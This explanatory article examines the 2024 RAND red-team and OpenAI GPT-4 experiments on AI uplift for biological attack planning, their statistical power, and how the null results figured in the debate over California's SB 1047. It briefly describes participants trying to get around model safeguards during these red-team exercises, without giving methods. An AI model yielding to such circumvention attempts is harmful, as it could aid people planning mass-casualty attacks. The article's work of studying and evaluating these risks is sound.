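# How AI safety advocates answered studies that found no bioweapons uplift

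## What did the 2024 studies find, and which bill was at stake?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that learns from a very large body of text and can then answer questions and write in ordinary language. As these models improved, scientists and officials began to worry that one might help a terrorist make a biological weapon by supplying knowledge the terrorist lacked. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to test their most advanced systems for this danger and report the results to the federal government.

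In January 2024, two research groups published experiments on bioweapons uplift, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from the models of the day. A week after the second study appeared, a California state senator introduced SB 1047, a bill that would require developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against disasters, including biological attacks. Opponents argued that there was no evidence to support such a law. Safety advocates, who wanted legal duties to prevent catastrophic harm from the most capable models, had to explain why the law was worth having when the best available experiments had found so little.

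### Uplift and null results

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model beyond what other tools, such as the internet, would give them. A model that produces alarming text gives no uplift if anyone with a search engine can find the same material in a few minutes. Before 2024, testers had coaxed models into giving out information about biological threats. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) points out that those tests almost entirely left out the comparison with existing sources.

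To measure uplift, researchers randomly assign people to two groups, giving one group a model and the internet and the other only the internet. Both groups do the same task, and experts score the work. The average scores will differ somewhat even if the model is useless, because people differ. So the researchers calculate a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one they observed if the model made no difference. By convention, a gap is statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

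A null result means that researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in a study. It does not prove that there is no difference, since a small study can miss a real one.

### RAND's red teams

The first study came from RAND, a nonprofit research institute that advises policymakers. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the part of the attacker. Participants worked in teams of three, ideally a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone who knew language models well. The exercise used four fictional scenarios, with villains ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company.

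Each scenario went to three teams. One had only the internet, one had the internet and a model labeled LLM A, and one had the internet and a model labeled LLM B. That made 12 main teams, eight with a model and four without. RAND did not name the models, which both dated from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write an attack plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member. Nobody did any laboratory work, so the exercise tested only planning.

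Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then judged the plans on a scale from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists scored biological feasibility and the security experts scored operational feasibility. During a two-day meeting, they heard the case for each plan's lowest and highest scores before settling on their final ones. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores into a "viability" score by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product). They preferred it to an ordinary average because an attack needs both the biology and the operation to work. A plan with a biological score of 5 and an operational score of 1 has an ordinary average of 3 but a geometric mean of 2.2.

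These were the viability scores of the 12 main teams:

| Scenario | Internet only | LLM A and internet | LLM B and internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher on average than teams with the internet alone (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). With both models pooled, teams with access to a model scored 0.22 points lower (p = 0.64). None of the differences was statistically significant. If LLM A made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 87 times in 100.

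The rows show that the averages are unsteady. LLM A's team scored 1.23 points higher than the internet-only team in the fourth scenario and 1.20 points lower in the third. The comparison closest to significance was on operational feasibility alone, where teams with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher (p = 0.14), but the same teams scored 0.50 points lower on biology (p = 0.68). Mouton and colleagues thought the operational advantage might be random variation and found no conclusive evidence in the chat logs that it came from the model.

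No plan was good enough to work. Every plan scored below 7, where the scale's "satisfactory" band began, whether or not its writers had access to an AI model.

Interviews and chat logs gave some idea of why the models helped so little. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. One team said it saved time but offered nothing beyond the published literature. LLM B answered more freely but in small pieces, and its users had to check its answers. The experiment therefore partly measured how well the two products' safeguards held up against people trying to get past them. Mouton and colleagues did not test models without safeguards or models given further training for the purpose.

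They also ran three extra teams, all on the third scenario. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. The third team knew language models very well, including ways around their safeguards, and earned the highest score, 5.24. This is weak evidence of uplift, because its members relied mainly on careful reading of scientific papers and did not need the model for the central parts of their plan. Their score also came from only four experts, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' marks by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. That is plausible, and it also means that an experiment with 12 teams had little chance of detecting a modest effect.

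Overall, they found that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of the models available in summer 2023. They did not measure how far beyond, and they left open how long the finding would hold. The results, they wrote, "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk." RAND gave policymakers a shorter version in a newsletter item of January 25, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), which stated that current models did not increase the operational risk of an attack by a nonstate group and that research should continue. Walsh (2024), who compared the two January studies for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that conclusions worded this way might overstate the result, since the teams had only written plans.

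### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4

OpenAI published its own study on January 31, 2024. It had more participants than RAND's and took much less of their time. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Each participant worked alone, in a supervised session of up to five hours, on five tasks that followed the stages of creating a biological threat. Each task involved a different agent and process so that no participant would learn how to make a particular weapon from start to finish.

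The experts with a model had a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version, and they spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. A larger gain among the experts could therefore come from their training, the less restricted model, or both.

Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote the tasks and the marking scheme, and the graders did not know which answers came from participants who had access to a model. They gave separate marks out of 10 for accuracy (whether the answer included the necessary steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

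Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 points among the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points among the experts and 0.41 among the students. OpenAI warned that the gain in completeness might partly reflect the models' longer outputs, since people who find a detail online do not always write it down. Innovation scores were low for everyone. GPT-4 did not save time, as tasks took about 20 to 30 minutes with or without it, and the participants who had it rated the tasks no easier.

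None of these gains was statistically significant by the test OpenAI chose. The more comparisons a researcher makes, the more likely one of them is to look significant by luck, so OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold by the number of comparisons. OpenAI added in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested that measure alone. Walsh reports that critics pointed to this and argued that the correction was the wrong choice for the purpose.

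OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. This is a weaker claim than saying it gave none. The company thought the unrestricted model might well improve experts' access to information about biological threats. It said its conclusion may have differed from RAND's because it used that model, a larger sample, and different tasks and scoring.

Both sides of the later argument could find support in OpenAI's discussion. Its researchers were surprised by how much dangerous information was already easy to find online. Because bioterrorism is nonetheless rare, they judged that attackers were more likely held back by a lack of laboratory access and expertise than by a lack of information, which supports the view that a chatbot adds little. But they also argued that the usual statistical methods guard mainly against false alarms, whereas missing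 a real danger in a safety test may be far worse. They could not say how large a gain in these scores would be dangerous, because nobody had worked that out.

Both groups tested models from 2023, which are now several generations old, so the scores above don't show what current models can do. RAND has since published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) reach a very different conclusion, arguing that newer models can already guide motivated users.

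### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that promote it, and SB 1047 had three. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, and Encode Justice is a youth organization concerned with AI policy. Economic Security California, which works on economic policy, was attracted by a provision that would have created a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

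The bill applied only to models above a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The threshold was 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's 2023 order. In the press release that launched the bill, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Scott Wiener's office promised that the threshold would reach only systems substantially more powerful than any in existence. In a statement included in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for its April 2 hearing, Wiener wrote that the largest models yet trained had probably used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. On that estimate, the law would not have covered GPT-4 or either of the models in RAND's study.

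Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a "covered model" also had to cost more than $100 million to train. A developer who spent more than $10 million heavily retraining an existing covered model could fall under the bill too. From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute threshold.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other disasters of comparable severity.

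The bill's legal definitions included uplift without using the word. In the spring version, a model had a "hazardous capability" only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model. The final text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in other public sources. A model that only repeated what was on the web, which is roughly what RAND found in 2023, could not cause a critical harm under the bill by doing so. The two January studies were therefore directly relevant to the kind of danger the bill described, even though they tested models it did not cover.

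Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026, made developers report safety incidents within 72 hours, and let the state's Attorney General sue.

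The Senate passed the bill on May 21, according to the timeline in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). In mid-August Wiener softened it with amendments that, according to Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024), dropped a proposed state oversight division and the criminal penalties for perjury, and replaced a duty of "reasonable assurance" with one of "reasonable care". The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that the new standard requires a developer to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28, the Senate gave its final approval the next day, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

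Companies and scientists disagreed about the bill. Kohler notes that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and OpenAI argued that national security risks such as the spread of biological weapons were a matter for the federal government. Anthropic, another leading developer, cautiously supported the bill after the Legislature adopted some of the changes Anthropic had suggested. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported it from the start.

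Wiener did not dispute what the January studies had found about existing models. In his statement to the Judiciary Committee, he said that these models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but displayed "warning signs" that substantially larger ones might. Safety advocates made three replies to the charge that this was too little evidence for a law. First, they said that the bill was for future models and for agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, so experiments on 2023 chatbots could not settle whether it was needed. Second, they said that a null result from a weak model does not show that a stronger one is safe. Third, they said that a duty to test places little burden on a developer if the tests never find anything dangerous.

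## How did opponents use the lack of evidence against the bill?

The opponents' best argument was that a state should not legally require developers to prevent a danger until someone has shown that AI models add to it. In early 2024, nobody had shown this for biological weapons. A group of researchers published a careful version of this standard of proof three weeks after Wiener introduced SB 1047. Members of Congress took it up that summer, and trade groups then cited those members.

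### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and does not discuss SB 1047. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but some worked for organizations with a stake in open models, such as Meta. They accepted that these models carry special dangers, because a developer who publishes a model's parameters cannot take them back or see what people do with the copies.

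Opponents wanted to know a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing technology and information already make possible. As with uplift, the usual comparison is with the internet, but it can also be with a closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service. In that case the analyst has to check whether the closed model's safeguards work.

Kapoor and colleagues drew on computer security to set out six steps for assessing a misuse risk. They applied the steps to seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse. For biology, they chose a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues on whether releasing the weights of future models would give many people access to pandemic agents.

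1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst describes the attacker, the attacker's resources and the method. Gopal and colleagues did this clearly: they were worried about people without training obtaining and making a pandemic pathogen.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** This means the danger that would exist without open models. Gopal and colleagues did not analyze how a lone attacker or a small group might attempt bioterrorism without them.
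3. **Describe the existing defenses.** Gopal and colleagues did part of this. They noted that few researchers can assemble an influenza virus, but they left out controls on raw materials and on the benchtop machines that make DNA.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The analyst asks whether the model gives attackers something new or gets them past a defense that used to work. Gopal and colleagues made no comparison with the internet, and did not consider how people might get around a closed model's safeguards.
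5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself.** Defenses can improve in response to a new threat. Gopal and colleagues proposed legal liability and insurance, without evidence that either would work.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Gopal and colleagues did not examine their assumptions about how models would improve.

Kapoor and colleagues found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven studies. They stressed that an incomplete analysis may still be correct, but is too weak on its own to show that open models increase the risk. In their own assessments of two other kinds of misuse, they judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. They made no such assessment for biological weapons, so they concluded only that nobody had demonstrated a marginal risk there, not that the risk was low.

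In a footnote, opponents summarized the RAND and OpenAI experiments as finding that language models do not "significantly" increase access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet. This is looser than the results, since RAND had scored attack plans and OpenAI had not ruled out a real gain for experts. "Significantly" is accurate in the statistical sense, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the effect was known to be small. They added that information may not be an attacker's main obstacle, so stronger defenses may be possible after the attacker has the information.

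They advised governments to pay for research that is independent of developers. If that research showed a large enough marginal risk, governments could consider further measures, such as strengthening the likely targets of attack. They thought that policies placing a heavy compliance burden on open developers needed sufficient justification first. They also acknowledged that the framework cannot weigh a model's benefits against its risks and does not account for dangers that nobody has yet thought of. The second limit matters here because the bill covered models that did not yet exist.

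The opponents' criticism of the research still largely holds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools. But it also warns that a comparison made on the day of release cannot settle how much harm will follow, because users can retrain an open model in ways that weaken its protections.

Supporters of SB 1047 accepted the idea of marginal risk, which was part of the bill's definitions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) thought the spring wording exempted too much, and in June it proposed narrowing the exemption. Under the spring wording, the maker of a robot that stabbed people could argue that a person could just as easily have used a knife. Wiener and the sponsors told the committee that they had only meant to exclude information that people could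 easily find elsewhere. The two sides therefore roughly agreed on what an AI model would have to add to count as dangerous, but they disagreed about whether the evidence had to come before the law or whether the law could require developers to look for it.

### The federal advice to monitor

The opponents gained support from the federal government that summer. Biden's 2023 order had asked the Commerce Department for a report on open-weight models, and one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), published it on July 30, 2024. The agency considered restricting such models, monitoring them, or accepting and promoting openness. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict them "at this time". It recommended that officials collect evidence, evaluate it and act on what they found, while keeping the option of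 restricting some models later. According to the agency's fact sheet, NTIA (2024), the advice against restrictions applied to "currently available systems".

NTIA's report on open model weights was useful to opponents of SB 1047 because it supports their view that there was no case for restrictions in mid-2024. It is much less useful to them for the next generation of models. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's view that even with perfect forecasts of what models could do, measuring their marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult". NTIA also acknowledged that, unless research and monitoring improved, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might emerge only after dangerous models already existed. That is a serious weakness in a plan to watch and then respond, since nobody can recall an open model after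 its release.

### The letters from Congress

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, was the senior minority-party member of the House science committee. On August 7 she wrote to Wiener asking the Legislature to set SB 1047 aside for further study. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties or create harmful weapons (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), citing Kapoor and colleagues in a footnote.

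The citation supports only part of what Lofgren wrote. Kapoor and colleagues asked whether open models add to existing risks, and found that most studies were too incomplete to show whether they do. Lofgren applied this finding to advanced models in general, including closed ones, and left out that the research was insufficient to settle the matter. Her letter could lead readers to conclude that scientists had looked hard for the danger and found little, but Kapoor and colleagues' main complaint was that researchers had not looked properly.

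Her other objections were stronger. She argued that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were underdeveloped, and that developers did not yet have standardized tests for whether a system could cause a critical harm. She contrasted the bill's "hypothetical" risks with misinformation, discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes, which were already hurting people. On open models, she cited the NTIA report.

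On August 15 Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) names Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa as the other signers. They wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and again accused the bill's authors of favoring extreme scenarios over existing harms. The signers called it "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on a state bill, according to a newspaper report on the Government Technology site. They expected SB 1047 to bring "very little public safety benefit".

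After Wiener amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas on August 19. They welcomed some of the changes, including new public reporting requirements, but still saw a "lack of evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law at this time". Their evidence was mainly about the state of the science, including disagreements over definitions within AI safety research and a paper questioning whether models really gain new abilities in sudden jumps. They also cited testimony that the linguist Emily Bender gave to the science committee in October 2023, three months before the RAND and OpenAI studies came out.

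Opponents' most substantial argument was for federal rules on the physical tools needed to make biological and other weapons of mass destruction, as a way to prevent AI models from helping people make them. The argument is strong because an attacker with an excellent plan still needs materials and equipment, and controls on those work whether the plan came from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. It also fits OpenAI's judgment that attackers were held back more by a lack of laboratory access and expertise than by a lack of information. According to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*, the heads of leading AI companies have since backed the idea, asking Congress in June 2026 to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. They called the evidence on AI and bioweapons "genuinely mixed" but thought the trend justified acting.

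Controls on equipment do not make testing pointless, since Congress could regulate DNA orders while California required developers to test their models. Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that the bill would achieve little because someone in another state could publish a dangerous version of an open model and Californians could download it. Wiener had already answered part of this in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), his August 11 reply to Lofgren. The bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever the developer was based, though it would still have missed a developer with no business there. Eshoo had herself warned of the danger when she introduced an earlier bill on AI and biosecurity. According to Vote Smart, she said that without safeguards, people could use AI to design lethal new biological agents.

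### The industry's letters

Trade groups were blunter about the lack of evidence. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained in the spring that developers would have to guard against nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) wanted the state to wait for the U.S. AI Safety Institute to finish its work on standards.

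Lofgren's letter gave these groups a respected ally. CalChamber (2024) was publicizing the letter by August 9, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) referred to it on August 22 when asking Newsom to veto the bill, whose requirements the Chamber called "premature". OpenAI, which had run one of the January experiments, wrote that it shared Lofgren's concerns and quoted her warning that companies might leave California.

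On August 27, eight organizations sent Newsom a joint letter urging him to veto the bill. They included NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and the R Street Institute, a think tank. They called the harms the bill was meant to prevent "entirely theoretical" and pointed out that nobody had misused an AI model to cause a mass-casualty event. They also quoted recent academic research that found that large language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, and so "pose no existential threat to humanity".

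That research was about whether models pick up new skills by themselves. It has some bearing on the part of the bill about models committing crimes with little human supervision, but almost none on biological weapons, where the worry was that a person would use what the model had already learned. A model that can't teach itself new skills could still explain a laboratory procedure to someone who wanted to misuse it.

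The opponents' main letters do not cite the January experiments, which did test that worry. Lofgren did not cite them on August 7, and neither did she and Eshoo on August 19, the eight organizations, or the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. They also do not appear in CalChamber's *Vote “No” on SB 1047*, an alert to legislators that dismissed "speculative" weapons risks, or in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, an earlier appeal objecting that the bill required developers to guarantee safety in advance. The clearest connection to the experiments is indirect. Lofgren cites Kapoor and colleagues in a footnote, and they cite RAND and OpenAI in a footnote of their own.

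Supporters of the bill did not engage much with the experiments either. In his reply to Lofgren, Wiener relied on press interviews with biosecurity experts, warnings from Anthropic and federal guidance. He cited a document OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 but did not mention the company's later experiment. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, also answered the House Democrats, writing in *Setting the Record Straight* that AI systems had already given "practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons". This claim went further than anything RAND or OpenAI had found.

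### Three different claims

Opponents who cited a lack of evidence could mean that no disaster had happened, that nobody had measured any uplift, or that nobody had a reliable test for it. They often switched between these claims as if they were the same.

Nobody had used an AI model to cause mass casualties, but this was poor evidence about the models the bill would cover, which were supposed to be more powerful than any then in use. Bioterrorism is also rare, so a few years without an attack would be expected even if chatbots had made one somewhat easier. The eight organizations concluded that the law should punish people who misuse AI, but punishment would do little to stop a first attack by someone who expected to die in it or to avoid being caught.

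The January studies address the claim that nobody had measured any uplift. That claim was correct if "measured" means a statistically significant result. Even the Assembly privacy committee, which supported the bill, thought it unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. This is a good reason not to regulate the models of early 2024. How strongly it applies to later models depends on how sensitive the experiments were and how fast the models were improving.

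The complaint about testing was the hardest for supporters to answer. If no test can show whether a model is dangerous, a developer cannot be sure that it has obeyed the law. OpenAI had a similar problem in January, when it could not say how large a gain in scores would be dangerous. Wiener replied that federal officials had just published detailed draft guidance and that the largest developers had already promised to run such tests. He added that a legislature that waited for complete standards would never pass anything.

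The complaint about testing also undermines the reassurance that opponents drew from the lack of measured uplift. If the tests are too crude to detect danger, finding nothing with them is weak evidence of safety, and if they are good enough to reassure people, a law can reasonably require them. Opponents could avoid this conflict by claiming only that nobody could yet tell whether the models added to the risk, and that the state should not attach legal liability to a question nobody could answer. Lofgren's letters mostly support that position. It is a serious argument against the bill, but it gives no reason to think the danger was small.

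## What can a null result from one model say about the next?

Safety advocates needed an answer for people who found the RAND and OpenAI results reassuring, though they did not have to show that the models of 2023 were dangerous, because SB 1047 would not have covered them. They answered with a version of an old maxim in statistics, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Douglas Altman and Martin Bland made it the title of a 1995 paper, and according to a later paper, *Replication of null results*, researchers still often take a non-significant result as a sign of no effect.

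The maxim is only partly right, because a null result can be good evidence. If someone searches a small room thoroughly and doesn't find the keys, the keys are probably somewhere else, but they may well be in the room if the person only glanced through the door.

Anyone who used the January studies to argue against regulating future models had to infer first that the lack of a statistically significant difference meant the tested model gave no uplift, and then that a stronger model wouldn't either.

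### How large a gain the experiments could detect

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect is real. It goes up with the number of participants and the size of the effect, and goes down when scores vary more for other reasons. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which means they would miss a real effect of the expected size one time in five.

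Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point in viability on their 9-point scale, but they could still have missed a real gain of that size or more. Their published figures show why. For each comparison, they gave the gap between the groups and a t-value, which is the gap divided by its standard error (a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance if they repeated the study). Dividing the gap by the t-value therefore gives the standard error, which is 0.22 / 0.49, or about 0.45 points, when the two models are pooled, and 0.12 / 0.17, or about 0.7 points, for LLM A alone.

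With so few teams, an observed gap had to be a little over 2.2 standard errors to be statistically significant, or about 1.0 point for the pooled comparison. If the models really had raised scores by 1.0 point, chance would have pushed the observed gap below that threshold about half the time. The study had 80% power only if the true gain was at least about 1.4 points for the pooled models, or more than 2 points for LLM A alone. A true gain of a little over half a point would have been significant about one time in five.

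These are big gains. The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 on RAND's scale, where a 3 means significant flaws that need substantial revision and a 5 means several modest flaws. The experiment could therefore easily have missed an improvement that a reader of the plans would notice. But turning an ordinary team's plan into a workable one would have taken a gain of about 3.5 points, which RAND would very probably have detected. The null result is good evidence that the two models, with their safeguards on, did not help that much.

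Mouton and colleagues also estimated that detecting a difference as small as 0.22 points would take a sample ten times larger. Detecting it with 80% power would take more than thirty times as many teams, or about 400 teams of three. Nobody is likely to run that experiment, and it isn't clear that anyone should, since a gain of 0.22 points may not matter.

OpenAI acknowledged the same weakness, writing that its 100 participants allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected". Each comparison set 25 people with GPT-4 against 25 without it. With groups of that size and the one-sided test OpenAI used, a study has 80% power only if the true gain is at least 0.7 standard deviations. OpenAI also corrected for multiple comparisons, which increases that minimum. It looked at five measures on five tasks in two groups of participants, for a total of 50 comparisons. If it divided the usual 0.05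 threshold by all 50, the minimum would be about 1.2 standard deviations.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI should not have applied the correction. He wrote that it makes sense when someone runs many tests without a clear hypothesis, but that OpenAI had an obvious one from the start, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He is right about this, and the gain in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if OpenAI had tested only that.

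Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He noted that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and that five coin flips all land heads only 1 time in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent, as coin flips are. If the GPT-4 group happened to include abler biologists, it would tend to lead on every task. He also pointed out that on the formulation task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8 out of 10, against one of the 25 without it. If five successes fell at random among 50 people, four or more would land in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

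Still, whether OpenAI's experiment produced a null result depends on a debatable choice of method, so the experiment is a poor basis for saying that scientists looked for uplift and found none.

### Why a useful model might still produce a null result

A larger sample would not have fixed every problem with the study. Mouton and colleagues offered several explanations for their result besides the models' limits. The participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, or the design of the exercise may have kept any team from producing a viable plan. Either problem, they wrote, could lead to a null result even if the models had a dangerous capability. They also thought planning a biological attack might be very hard.

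Walsh, writing in March 2024, thought policymakers should treat the two reports as a guide to better research, not as definitive findings. One of his complaints was that scores don't show why a plan failed. Two plans can get the same mark for different mistakes, and comparing the mistakes might show where a model had helped. OpenAI's accuracy score had this problem because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the task. Someone who used GPT-4 to get everything right except one early detail could therefore score about the same as someone who found almost nothing. OpenAI's reason was that a real attacker who failed at a basic step could not go on. That makes sense for measuring danger, but it makes the score a poor measure of how much the model helped.

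Walsh also wanted RAND to name its models, because otherwise readers can't tell what kind of model the finding applies to. His objection that OpenAI had used only one threat scenario is less convincing, since the study's five tasks each involved a different biological agent.

OpenAI listed further limits that could have hidden uplift. For security reasons, its participants used GPT-4 without tools such as web browsing and data analysis. Participants given the model were also free to ignore it, and some never used it. The five-hour limit probably mattered less, because only two of the 100 participants failed to finish.

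On the other hand, the experiments could make the models look more useful than they were, since better answers on paper may not help someone who can't keep a cell culture alive. So the studies may have understated how much a determined person could learn from the models and overstated how much that learning would matter. A larger sample would have reduced random noise in the scores, but it would not have fixed either problem.

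### How much a null result should change someone's mind

A null result is evidence against uplift if it is more likely with a useless model than with a useful one. The strength of this evidence depends on the study's statistical power.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks a model has a 50% chance of giving uplift of the size a study is designed to detect. The study has a 5% false-positive rate, so a model without uplift produces a null result 95% of the time. Imagine 200 such models, 100 with uplift and 100 without.

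- **Power of 20%.** Of the 100 models with uplift, 80 produce a null result anyway. So do 95 of the 100 models without it. That makes 175 null results, and 80 of them, or 46%, come from models that do give uplift. The study has lowered the person's belief from 50% to 46%.
- **Power of 90%.** Only 10 of the models with uplift produce a null result, along with the same 95 without it. Now 10 out of 105, or about 10%, come from models that give uplift. Belief falls from 50% to 10%.

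The starting belief matters too. Someone who was 90% sure of uplift would still be 88% sure after the weak study, but only 49% sure after the strong one. Someone who started at 10% would end at 9% after the weak study or 1% after the strong one.

This illustration uses only whether the result was significant. *Evidence against vs. in favour of a null hypothesis* argues that researchers should not read a non-significant p-value as support for "no effect", however large the study, and should instead compare how likely the finding would be if there were no effect and if there were one. RAND's published scores allow a rough version of this comparison. If someone starts out 50% confident that there is uplift, and counts a true gain of half a point as uplift, the pooled result would lower their confidence to about 25%, mainly because teams with a model did slightly worse than teams without one.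 The result for LLM A alone would lower it only to about 46%.

The LLM A figure is more relevant to safety than the average of the two models, because an attacker would choose the more helpful one. Using it slightly favors the advocates, since it means picking the better model after seeing the scores. RAND's experiment left belief in a half-point gain from that model almost unchanged, but lowered belief in a two-point gain from 50% to under 10%. A fair summary in early 2024 would have been that the models of summer 2023 probably did not help attack planners a great deal, and that nobody knew whether they helped a little.

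### From one model to the next

Even a perfect study of GPT-4 would not have settled the argument over SB 1047. The bill was meant for much larger models, so opponents also had to argue that the studies' findings would hold for those models.

A finding of uplift generalizes to later models more reliably than a finding of no uplift. If one model can help someone plan an attack, a more capable successor presumably can too, unless the developer adds better safeguards. But the successor to a model that can't help might still be able to. To continue the illustration, suppose the next model gives uplift with a probability of 95% if the current one does, and 30% if it doesn't. The forecast for the next model is then 30% plus 65% of the probability someone assigns to uplift from the current one.

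| | Before the study | After a null result with 20% power | After a null result with 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model gives uplift | 50% | 46% | 10% |
| Next model gives uplift | 63% | 60% | 36% |

A weak study that finds no uplift barely changes the forecast for the next model. The advocates' slogan, "absence of evidence is not evidence of safety," is accurate in that case, and it fits the January studies fairly well for all but large gains. A strong study that finds no uplift lowers the forecast from 63% to 36%, and repeating the slogan after such a study would ignore relevant information.

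The forecast depends heavily on the 30%, which is the chance that a stronger model gives uplift when the current one does not. Someone who expects very fast progress might put it at 80%, and a null result from the strong study would then lower their forecast only from 88% to 81%. Someone who expects slow progress might put it at 5%, and the same result would lower their forecast from 50% to 14%. Two careful people can therefore agree on what the study showed about the current model and still make very different forecasts for the next one.

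RAND's January experiments did not measure how far attack planning lay beyond the models' abilities, so Mouton and colleagues left two possibilities open. The task might lie "just beyond" what the models could do, in which case the next versions would manage it, or it might be so complex that language models never would.

They also cited an experiment on management consultants that helps explain why it is hard to judge how far a model is from being useful. Consultants who used a language model improved the quality of their work by more than 40% on tasks within its abilities, but were 19% less likely to reach the right answer on tasks beyond them. The slightly lower scores of RAND's teams with a model fit the second result. But a model one version away from being useful could produce the same scores as a model ten versions away.

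Marcus made a similar point about OpenAI's experiment. He wrote that even if GPT-4 was not good enough to get a malicious expert over the last hurdle, we could conclude nothing from that about GPT-5. This goes a bit too far, since a strong null result for GPT-4 would have been some evidence about GPT-5, but it is close to true of the experiment OpenAI actually ran.

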